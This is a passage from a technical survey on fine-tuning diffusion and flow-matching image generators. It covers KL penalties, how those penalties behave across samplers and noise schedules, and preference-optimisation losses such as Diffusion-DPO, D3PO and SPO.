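$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

The gap between the two sides is the average difference between the routes the two models take to the same image. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, point out that a closely related bound is exact when those routes have the same distribution. Two models that produce identical images by different routes have an image KL of zero but a positive path KL, so the penalty can also count changes that no viewer could see.

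### The price of one step

For one denoising step, the formula for two Gaussians of equal width gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

The training code computes the penalty by passing the same noisy image through the fine-tuned network and a frozen copy of the reference network, then taking the squared distance between the two predicted means. The only extra computation is the reference network's forward pass.

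Suppose fine-tuning shifts each of the 16,384 coordinates by 0.01 at a step whose noise has standard deviation 0.1. The squared distance is 16,384 × 0.0001 = 1.64, and dividing by twice the noise variance, 2 × 0.01, gives a KL of about 82 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) for that single step.

The KL is this large even though each coordinate moves by only a tenth of the noise, which the eye would miss. KL divergence measures how easily a statistical test could tell the two distributions apart, and a test can average over all the coordinates. The shift moves that average by 0.01, while noise moves it by only 0.1/128 ≈ 0.0008, so the shift is 12.8 standard deviations. A generator that drops 99 of its 100 kinds of picture has an image KL of only 4.6 nats, so the penalty can be many times larger for a small, uniform shift than for a collapse that every user would notice.

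Computing the KL with the exact formula avoids the noise that comes from estimating it from samples. *Flow-DPPO* shows that the log-ratio of one sampled step equals the KL, up to sign, plus random noise with standard deviation $\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|/\sigma_t$. The paper compares the new network with the previous one, but the algebra is the same for a reference model. With the shift of 0.01, the KL is 82 and the noise is 12.8. With a shift of 0.0001, the KL is 0.008 and the noise is 0.13, about 16 times larger. Sampling is therefore least reliable when the two models are close, which is how the penalty is supposed to keep them.

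### DPOK's objective and the term it drops

Fan and colleagues gave the reward and the penalty separate weights. Written as a quantity to maximise, their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\, \tilde R(x_0, c) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}_t\Big]$$

Only the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ affects the optimum. Training on one prompt used $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.01$, so one extra point of ImageReward offset 1,000 nats of path KL. Training on many prompts used a lower $\beta$ of 0.001, so one point offset 10,000 nats.

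Their training follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\, \tilde R(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}_t\Big]$$

which is not quite the gradient of the objective. Changing the network affects the path KL in two ways. It changes how far each step departs from the reference at a given noisy image, and it changes which noisy images the model reaches. The formula above includes only the first effect. The missing term is

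$$-\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}_t \sum_{t' > t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t'-1}\mid x_{t'}, c)\Big]$$

Since $t$ counts down during generation, steps with $t' > t$ come earlier. The term would make an early step less likely if it led to states where later steps depart far from the reference. Fan and colleagues left it out to save computation and reported that training worked well without it.

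To see what the omission can change, suppose the first denoising step chooses between two layouts, A and B, which the reference model picks equally often. Layout A always leads to an image with reward 0.7. Layout B leads to an image with reward 1 in 10% of cases and reward 0 otherwise. With a penalty coefficient of 0.2, the tilted distribution gives B 32% of the samples, but training with the truncated gradient settles at 77% (assuming the network can represent any choice probabilities). After fine-tuning, B's average reward is 0.94. The first step's gradient includes that reward but omits the 1.96 nats of KL divergence that the later steps add to reach it. The later steps are still penalised for their own departures from the reference model, but the early steps shift towards any region where the reward is high after heavy modification, and such a region may well contain an exploit.

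Liu and colleagues first write an objective for Flow-GRPO that subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step, but the loss they optimise computes advantages from the image reward alone and adds the KL as a separate term. Its gradient therefore also ignores how earlier steps affect the KL penalty at later ones.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, observe that the optimum of the path objective is hard to track because the value of each step depends on the fine-tuned model's later behaviour, which is still unknown. They instead score each step by the reward the pretrained model would earn if it continued from there. This gives a closed formula for the best single step but also changes the target. In the example with two layouts, the pretrained model earns only 0.1 on average from B, and B's share falls to 5%. The three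 objectives therefore give B 32%, 77% and 5% of the samples, even though all of them carry a KL penalty with the same coefficient.

### Why coefficients do not transfer

Values of $\beta$ are hard to compare across papers because the KL divergence produced by a given change depends on the set-up. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of coordinates, so the same shift in each coordinate produces four times the divergence. Halving the standard deviation of a step's noise also quadruples it. For a sample with 16,384 coordinates, code that averages the squared difference over coordinates instead of summing it makes the penalty 16,384 times smaller at the same $\beta$.

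The number of steps has a subtler effect. If every step keeps the same noise and the same shift, doubling the steps doubles the path KL. But finer steps usually have smaller shifts and less noise. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, write generation in continuous time, where the sum becomes an integral:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\int \frac{\|b_\theta(x_t,t) - b_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2}{2\sigma(t)^2}\, dt\right]$$

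Here $b$ is the drift, the average direction in which the sampler moves, and $\sigma(t)$ is the rate at which it adds noise. If this integral is finite, the path KL converges to a fixed value as the steps get finer.

The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 for GenEval and OCR and to 0.01 for PickScore, but GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In units of the original reward, the penalty per nat of KL is therefore $\beta$ times that standard deviation. For four images scoring 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.17, so with $\beta = 0.04$ the penalty is 0.007 per nat. For scores of 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.504, it is 0.00007. The penalty becomes a hundred times weaker relative to the reward only because the images in the group score alike, which tends to happen late in training,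 when over-optimisation is most likely.

These large numbers also limit what the path KL can guarantee. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once the KL reaches 2 nats, and the shift of 0.01 added 82 nats in one step. To keep the total over 50 such steps below 2 nats, each coordinate could shift by only about 0.0002 per step. The true KL between images may be much smaller than the path KL, but nobody can compute it.

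*Flow-DPPO* derives a different guarantee, a lower bound on how much one update improves the average reward. The bound is the estimated improvement minus $2\xi(K-1)(K-2)D^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward, $K-1$ is the number of steps, and $D$ is the largest total variation distance between the new and previous model at any step. With ten steps, rewards up to 1 and a noise of 0.1, keeping the subtracted term below 0.1 requires a shift of less than about 0.00005 per coordinate. (The paper also gives a tighter version of this term that grows in proportion to the number of steps.) Both calculations suggest tuning $\beta$ by experiment, because realistic fine-tuning changes the model too much for either bound to give a useful guarantee.

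### Flow matching and the weight of each moment

A deterministic sampler has no usable path KL. From a given noisy image, each model moves to exactly one next point, and if the two points differ at all, the KL divergence between them is infinite. Flow-GRPO's stochastic sampler, which also supplies the variety that GRPO needs, solves this problem. With $t = 1$ as pure noise, one step of length $\Delta t$ towards the image is

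$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$$

The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_t$. The sampler removes a little more of that noise than a deterministic sampler would, to offset the fresh noise $\epsilon$ it adds.

The velocity enters the mean of this Gaussian with the factor $\Delta t\,\big(1 + \sigma_t^2(1-t)/2t\big)$, and the variance is $\sigma_t^2\Delta t$. Putting both into the formula for equal-width Gaussians gives Flow-GRPO's penalty:

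$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\Delta t}{2\sigma_t^2}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2 \|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

Liu and colleagues use the noise schedule $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ sets the overall noise level. With it, the expression in brackets becomes the constant $1 + a^2/2$, and the penalty simplifies to

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1}{a}\right)^2 \frac{1-t}{t}\; \|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

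The factor $(1-t)/t$ is 9 at $t = 0.1$, near the finished image, and 1/9 at $t = 0.9$, near pure noise. The same difference in velocity therefore adds 81 times as much to the penalty at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$.

The weights at the two moments differ even more when the penalty is written in terms of the clean image the network predicts, $x_t - t\,v_\theta$. Changing that prediction by a given amount requires a velocity change proportional to $1/t$, so the weight becomes $(1-t)/t^3$ and the ratio between the two moments rises to 6,561.

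Early steps determine the layout and late steps the detail, so this penalty restrains changes of detail far more than changes of layout. The formula predicts that learning fine grid patterns and artificial textures should incur a larger penalty. Gigantic lettering, duplicated objects or a single composition for every seed should incur a much smaller one, since they can be determined while the picture is still mostly noise. A large reward can still outweigh the penalty on a texture. The weighting is correct because a change in the predicted mean at high noise is hard to detect among the random variation and so carries little information. If the steps had equal weights, the sum would no longer be a path KL.

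The penalty also depends on the noise level $a$. The factor $(a/2 + 1/a)^2$ is 3.2 at $a = 0.7$, the value Liu and colleagues used, and 101 at $a = 0.1$. Lowering $a$ from 0.7 to 0.1 with $\beta$ unchanged would therefore multiply the penalty for the same deviation by 32. The number of steps matters too, because the weight grows steeply near $t = 0$. If the velocity difference is the same size throughout, the path KL over 40 equal steps is 1.7 times that over the 10 steps used in training.

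Changing the sampler changes the relative weights of the steps, so no single factor can convert a penalty coefficient for one sampler into an equivalent coefficient for another. *Flow-DPPO* also considers coefficients-preserving sampling (CPS), which adds less noise than Flow-GRPO's sampler and has its own stochasticity setting between 0 and 1. With that setting at 0.5 and ten steps, the penalty for a given velocity difference is almost the same under both samplers at $t = 0.5$, but 2.4 times as large under CPS at $t = 0.2$.

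### The starting noise

The path objective has another departure from the tilted distribution built in, even when the gradient is exact and the optimiser perfect. Fine-tuning changes the denoising steps but leaves the distribution of starting noise alone. The best the model can do is to reweight, separately for each starting noise $x_T$, the images reachable from it:

$$p^*(x_0 \mid x_T) = \frac{1}{Z(x_T)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid x_T)\; e^{\tilde R(x_0)/\beta}$$

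The normaliser $Z(x_T)$ varies with the starting noise $x_T$, so averaging over starting noises does not generally give the tilted distribution. It would if $Z(x_T)$ were constant.

Suppose half of all starting noises lead only to ordinary images with reward 0, and each of the others has a 20% chance of leading to a good image with reward 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the tilted distribution contains 45% good images. A model that cannot choose its starting noise can raise the share of good images to 65% for the second group of noises but cannot change it for the first, so it reaches only 32% overall. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias. In the limit of a deterministic sampler, each starting noise leads to a single image, and the penalised optimum is the unchanged pretrained model. The upper bound on the image KL still holds, but the formula for the optimum fails,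 and so does any forecast of true quality that relies on the tilted distribution.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, remove the bias by also training the distribution of starting noise. They add its KL divergence from the original Gaussian to the penalty. At the optimum, each starting noise gets extra weight in proportion to $Z(x_T)$. In the example, the second half of the noises then makes up 70% of the samples, and 65% of 70% is the required 45%. Uehara and colleagues also prove that, at this optimum, the routes to any given image have the same distribution as in the pretrained model, so the gap in the bound is zero and the path KL equals the KL between images. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats the theory more rigorously and extends it to penalties from the wider family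 of f-divergences, which includes chi-squared.

This remedy requires a second model to generate the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues avoid this with a "memoryless" noise schedule for the sampler, which makes the finished image independent of the starting noise. $Z(x_T)$ is then constant, so the ordinary path penalty leads to the tilted distribution. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) gives the schedule for the straight-line paths of flow matching. With $t = 1$ as noise, it is $\sigma_t = \sqrt{2t/(1-t)}$, which is Flow-GRPO's schedule with $a = \sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ instead of 0.7.

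The effect of this difference depends on the number of steps. Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the case of Gaussian images exactly, and their solution implies that any positive $a$ erases the starting noise if the steps are infinitely fine, because $\sigma_t$ grows without limit near $t = 1$. A sampler with ten steps adds only a finite amount of noise. For coordinates with variance 1, the same solution gives a correlation between the noisy image at $t = 0.9$ and the finished image of 0.58 when $a = 0.7$ and 0.11 when $a = \sqrt 2$. A Flow-GRPO run with few steps therefore probably keeps some of the bias.

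Setting $a = \sqrt 2$ also makes the sampler's paths, followed backwards from image to noise, match the noising process from pretraining. The optimum of the penalised objective is then exactly the model that pretraining on the tilted images would have produced, and developers can run it with the usual deterministic sampler. Other values of $a$ don't guarantee this. Liu and colleagues train with a stochastic sampler and make their evaluation images with a deterministic one, so even the upper bound on the KL strictly applies only to the training sampler. However, they had a practical reason to use less noise, because raising $a$ from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no benefit, and raising it further degraded the training images until the reward fell to zero and training failed.

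Venkatraman and colleagues replace the penalised objective altogether. Their loss, relative trajectory balance, adjusts the model until every path satisfies

$$\log Z + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} = \frac{\tilde R(x_0)}{\beta}$$

A model that meets this condition on all paths samples the tilted distribution. Training can use paths from any source, including stored earlier samples. In a two-dimensional test, the pretrained model generated 25 clusters of points, and the target distribution kept nine. Reinforcement learning with a tuned KL penalty reproduced the target inaccurately, and without a penalty it collapsed onto a few clusters. Training with the new loss came close to the target. However, if the distribution of the starting noise stays fixed, the condition can hold on every path only when $Z(x_T)$ is constant.

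Generators that make an image in one or a few deterministic steps need a different approach, because all the variety in their images comes from the starting noise. In *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, Chang and Ye (2026) therefore leave the network unchanged and reweight the noise by $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$, scoring each noise sample by the image it produces. If the search samples from the reweighted noise, the images follow the tilted distribution exactly. Maximising the reward over the noise instead brings back reward hacking, because the search can reach inputs that the Gaussian almost never produces and that the network was not trained on.

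### Reverse and forward KL in training

Every penalty so far uses $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$, often called the reverse KL. The penalty that Fan and colleagues added to supervised fine-tuning uses the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$.

The forward KL equals a constant minus the average of $\log p_\theta(x_0)$ over the reference model's images, so minimising it means keeping those images likely. The ordinary denoising loss bounds $-\log p_\theta(x_0)$ from above, up to a constant, and can stand in for it. The supervised method already weighted each image's denoising loss by its reward, and the penalty simply adds a constant $\gamma$ to every weight:

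$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-D}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\tilde R(x_0,c) + \gamma\big)\sum_{t>1} \frac{\|x_0 - f_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the clean image that the network predicts, and $x_t$ is a noised version of an image $x_0$ that the pretrained model made. The D stands for data. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\gamma = 2$, the weights range from 2 to 3, so the best image counts only 1.5 times as much as the worst. The derivation requires $\tilde R + \gamma$ to be positive, but ImageReward scores can be negative. Fan and colleagues set negative weights to zero and found that training could fail otherwise.

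Their second version, KL-O, regularises the network's output instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-O}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t>1} \frac{\tilde R(x_0,c)\,\|x_0 - f_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c) - f_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

The published derivation of the second loss from the first applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which is not valid in general. (For the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.) The step holds on average if $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the exact mean of all clean images that could have produced $x_t$. In that ideal case, the two penalties push the network in the same direction on average, but KL-O does so with less randomness because its target is a mean rather than a single image. Any other difference between them comes from an imperfect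 reference model or a limited set of images. Fan and colleagues preferred KL-O because it improved visual quality more.

The supervised set-up takes less computation because the images are generated only once, but its penalty does not adapt to what the model learns to make. Fan and colleagues used 20,000 images from the pretrained model. If an exploit appears once in 10,000 samples, that set contains about two examples, and neither KL-D nor KL-O adds more, even if the fine-tuned model begins to produce exploits constantly. The reverse KL would reflect the change at the next update because it compares the two networks on the exploits.

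## Direct preference optimisation for diffusion models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also learns from a fixed set of images, but each training example contains a prompt $c$, an image $x^w$ that someone preferred (the winner) and an image $x^l$ that they rejected (the loser). Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO for language models in 2023. Later that year, Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted it to image generators as Diffusion-DPO in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. Diffusion-DPO doesn't generate images or use a reward model during training, but its loss is derived from the same KL-penalised objective as reinforcement learning.

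### From the tilted distribution to a loss on pairs

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for the model that maximises the penalised objective. DPO starts from a model and works out the reward for which that model would be the optimum. Solved for the reward, the tilted distribution gives

$$r(x, c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

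DPO replaces $p^*$ with the model being trained, $p_\theta$. The first term is then the *implicit reward*, which is positive for images that fine-tuning has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

The second term is a problem, because $Z(c)$ averages over every image the reference model could make. But the Bradley–Terry model of choice uses only the difference between two rewards, and both images in a pair have the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels. The negative log-probability of the recorded choices is then

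$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the *margin*, the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the same as giving each image a probability of 1/2 of being preferred. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin.

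### Extending the loss to the denoising path

The loss needs the density of a finished image, which no one can compute for a diffusion model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, describe how Diffusion-DPO replaces the KL between images with its upper bound, the path KL. An image's log-ratio then becomes the average log-ratio of the paths that lead to it:

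$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_0)}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T})} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T})}\right]\right)\right]$$

One of the two remaining obstacles is that the inner average runs over the noisy images through which the model would have reached each finished image, and sampling these backwards from a given image is intractable. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) describes the remedy, which is to sample the noisy images from the forward noising process $q$ instead. The code then only has to add noise to $x^w$ and $x^l$.

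The other obstacle is that the average sits inside the logarithm, so one update would need every step of both paths. A path's log-ratio is a sum over $T$ steps, which equals $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, and for a convex function Jensen's inequality states that the function of an average is at most the average of the function:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[u]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big]$$

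Moving the average outside therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, and each update can use a single random noise level.

What is left is the log-ratio of one denoising step. Given the clean image $x_0$ and the noisy image $x_t$, the noising process has a known Gaussian distribution for $x_{t-1}$. Averaging the log-ratio over that Gaussian gives a difference between two KL divergences, and each divergence reduces to a squared error in predicting the noise:

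$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}\right] = \omega_t\Big(\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\Big)$$

The weight $\omega_t$ is half the proportional change in the signal-to-noise ratio over the step. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with a constant. In the form that later papers use, the final loss is

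$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\underbrace{\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w)\|^2}_{\Delta^w} - \big(\underbrace{\|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l)\|^2}_{\Delta^l}\big)\Big)\right)\right]$$

Here $x_t^w$ and $x_t^l$ are noised versions of the two images, and $\epsilon^w$ and $\epsilon^l$ are the noises added to them. $\Delta^w$ is the change in denoising error on the winner since the start of fine-tuning, and $\Delta^l$ is the same for the loser. The margin is $\frac{\beta}{2}(\Delta^l - \Delta^w)$, so the loss falls when the model improves at denoising the winner relative to the loser. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets this as a margin between two rewards at each step. In one update, the trained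 and frozen networks each make one prediction per image, for four in total.

The $\beta$ in this loss differs from the penalty coefficient of the original objective. Li, Xu and colleagues note that in their version it absorbs both $T$ and the step weight. As with an explicit penalty, its scale also depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared error. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, $\beta = 2000$ with averaged errors is equivalent to $\beta \approx 0.12$ with summed errors.

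### What each approximation gives up

| Step in the derivation | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model of choice | Preferences that no single score can explain, such as A over B, B over C and C over A |
| A fixed set of pairs | Information about images unlike those in the set |
| Path KL instead of image KL | Independence from the route: two models that make the same images can differ in implicit reward |
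| Noising process instead of the model's own paths | Exactness, unless the model perfectly reverses the noising process |
| Jensen's inequality | The option of ranking a pair wrongly at some noise levels and making up for it at others |
| Constant weight instead of $\omega_t$ | The relative weights of the steps in the path KL |

DPO's equivalence to reinforcement learning depends on where the fixed set of preference pairs comes from. *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2025) states the original loss for two images drawn independently from the reference model. Pick-a-Pic V2, a dataset of human choices between images that several of these methods train on, contains images from other generators. A model fine-tuned on it may therefore learn about images it would rarely have generated, while learning nothing about some that it generates often.

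The bound from Jensen's inequality can be much larger than the original loss. Suppose the margin is 8 at one noise level and 0 at another. The average margin is 4, so the original loss is $-\log\sigma(4) \approx 0.018$. The bound averages the losses at the two levels, which gives 0.35, almost all of it from the level with zero margin. Training with the bound therefore pushes the model to favour the winner at every noise level, even where the two noisy images are barely distinguishable.

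The constant weight also shifts the emphasis towards high noise. In the original DDPM schedule with 1,000 steps, $\omega_t$ is about 0.6 at $t = 2$, where the image is almost finished, and about 0.0055 at $t = 500$. An exact path KL would therefore weight the same change in error about a hundred times more heavily at $t = 2$ than at $t = 500$.

### Explicit and implicit penalties

Take $\beta = 2000$, so that the factor in front of the errors is 1,000, and consider two models after some training. The first has become better at denoising the winner and worse at denoising the loser, each by 0.002:

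$$-1000 \times (-0.002 - 0.002) = 4, \qquad -\log\sigma(4) \approx 0.018$$

The second has become worse at both, by 0.002 on the winner and 0.006 on the loser:

$$-1000 \times (0.002 - 0.006) = 4, \qquad -\log\sigma(4) \approx 0.018$$

The two models have the same loss, even though the second now denoises the preferred image less well than the pretrained model did. The loss depends only on the difference between $\Delta^w$ and $\Delta^l$, so it can fall either because the model gets better at denoising the preferred image or because it gets worse at denoising both images, but more so for the rejected one.

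Raising the error on the loser can also keep reducing the loss for longer, because that error has no upper limit, whereas the error on the winner cannot fall below zero. The two images share a prompt and often look alike, so a change to the weights that raises the error on one may well raise it on the other. If both become less likely, some other images must become more likely, and the pair contains no information about which.

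A little algebra shows how this differs from an explicit KL penalty. Write $\delta = \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ for the departure from the reference model's prediction and $e = \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's own error. Then $\Delta = \|\delta\|^2 - 2\,e\cdot\delta$, and the margin becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(2\,e^w\!\cdot\delta^w - \|\delta^w\|^2 - 2\,e^l\!\cdot\delta^l + \|\delta^l\|^2\Big)$$

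An explicit penalty subtracts the squared departure $\|\delta\|^2$, up to a weight, from the reward at every step, so it penalises every departure from the reference model. In DPO, the same term has a minus sign for the preferred image and a plus sign for the rejected one. It therefore raises the loss on preferred images, but on rejected images any sufficiently large departure lowers the loss, whatever its direction.

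The reverse KL in reinforcement learning is computed on images the fine-tuned model currently generates, while DPO compares the fine-tuned and reference networks only on noised versions of the recorded pairs. An exploit that resembles none of the recorded images therefore has no effect on the DPO loss, even if the model produces it for every prompt.

DPO restrains the model mainly because its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video generator trained with DPO, gives the gradient as proportional to $\beta\,(1 - \sigma(u))$, where $u$ is the margin. The second factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.018 at a margin of 4, where a pair has lost over 96% of its influence. Reaching that margin requires a relative change in error of $8/\beta$, which is 0.004 at $\beta = 2000$ and 0.04 at $\beta = 200$. A larger $\beta$ thus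 keeps the model closer to the reference because each pair loses its influence after a smaller change in error.

The gradient of the DPO loss never reaches zero, because most pairs are labelled only once and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows. With a bounded reward and an explicit KL penalty, the optimal ratio of two images' probabilities is finite, whereas the DPO optimum for a pair with one label is an infinite ratio at any $\beta$. In practice, the length of training and conflicts between pairs that share the same weights determine where the model stops.

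### The proxy that remains

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever new images score well, so it actively searches for the reward model's errors. DPO has no separate reward model to search, which the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) counts as an advantage because there is no such model to misspecify.

According to the same survey, the diffusion model can to some extent serve as its own reward model, so DPO still relies on a proxy. Like PickScore, this implicit reward is learned from a finite set of human choices, and it extends them to new images through the generator's own weights. After removing ties from Pick-a-Pic V2, Li, Xu and colleagues had 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. If the people who made those choices tended to favour strong colours in a quick comparison, a DPO-trained model would learn that tendency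 as readily as a reward model would.

Many DPO pipelines also use a reward model to choose the winners. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) relabelled its training pairs with its own reward model so that the same model could evaluate the results fairly. The Step-Video-T2V paper proposed periodically retraining a reward model on new human labels as the generator changed. In such pipelines, the reward model's errors enter training through the labels. If the labels are fixed, the generator cannot search for more errors, but each round of new samples and labels partly restores the feedback that lets it do so.

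### Preferences at every step: D3PO and SPO

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) presented D3PO in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, having developed it at about the same time as Diffusion-DPO. Applying DPO to a whole path of 20 to 50 noisy images would take more than 100 GB of graphics memory, so they applied it to single steps. Their objective has a KL penalty for each step and replaces the reward with $Q^*(x_t, x_{t-1})$, the expected final reward if the generator moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ and then acts optimally. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with step probabilities in place of image probabilities.

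People can judge only finished images, so Yang and colleagues assume that every step towards the preferred image was better than the corresponding step towards the other. Diffusion-DPO relies on the same assumption. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that the order of preference can change during denoising. An image with the better layout might be preferred despite its poor texture, and training would then also reinforce the steps that produced that texture.

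D3PO's published optimum also omits a normaliser. It multiplies the reference probability by $\exp(Q^*/\beta)$ without dividing by a constant that depends on the current noisy image. Both of D3PO's paths start from the same noise, so this constant cancels at the first step. From the second step on, the paths have reached different noisy images, so their constants generally do not cancel.

D3PO draws its pairs from the current model, so the loss applies to images that the model actually makes. In the experiments with human feedback, each epoch's fine-tuned model also became the reference model for the next epoch, so the penalty covered only the latest epoch's changes. If every epoch reached its optimum for the same reward, each would multiply the distribution by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $n$ epochs would give the same result as a single run with coefficient $\beta/n$. In the example with three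 kinds of image at $\beta = 2$, the share of exploits would rise from 0.2% after one epoch to 91% after four. D3PO's protection comes instead from the people who judge each epoch's new images, because an exploit has to deceive them.

Step-aware preference optimisation (SPO) drops the assumption that a preference between two final images holds at every denoising step. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024), the generator draws several candidates for $x_{t-1}$ from the same $x_t$. A preference model trained on noisy images scores the candidates, and the best and worst form the pair for that step. Generation then continues from a randomly chosen candidate. At the noisiest steps, where candidates are hard to compare, SPO samples normally and makes no pairs.

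Because both candidates come from the same noisy image, the constant that D3PO omits cancels at every step. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2024) writes out the loss, which still contains the reference model. For two Gaussians of equal width, the margin simplifies to

$$\frac{\beta}{\sigma_t^2}\,(x_{t-1}^w - x_{t-1}^l)\cdot(\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}})$$

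The model can widen this margin only by moving its predicted mean in the direction from the worse candidate to the better one. Degrading both candidates, as in the second numerical case above, no longer helps by itself. But each pair constrains only one direction out of thousands. A shift at right angles to that direction leaves the loss unchanged however large it is, whereas an explicit KL penalty would grow with the square of the shift.

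SPO also brings back a separate model that scores new samples during training, so the diffusion model can again learn to exploit that model's errors. Scoring also takes a lot of compute, since it requires a pass through the diffusion model and then through the decoder that turns compressed images into pixels. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model* proposes using a diffusion model to score the noisy images directly. SPO doesn't work with a deterministic flow-matching sampler, because every candidate from the same $x_t$ would be identical.

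### Likes, dislikes and no reference model

Diffusion-KTO needs no pairs. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, train on single images that people liked or disliked, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U\!\left(w(x_0)\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} - Q_{\text{ref}}\Big)\right)\right]$$

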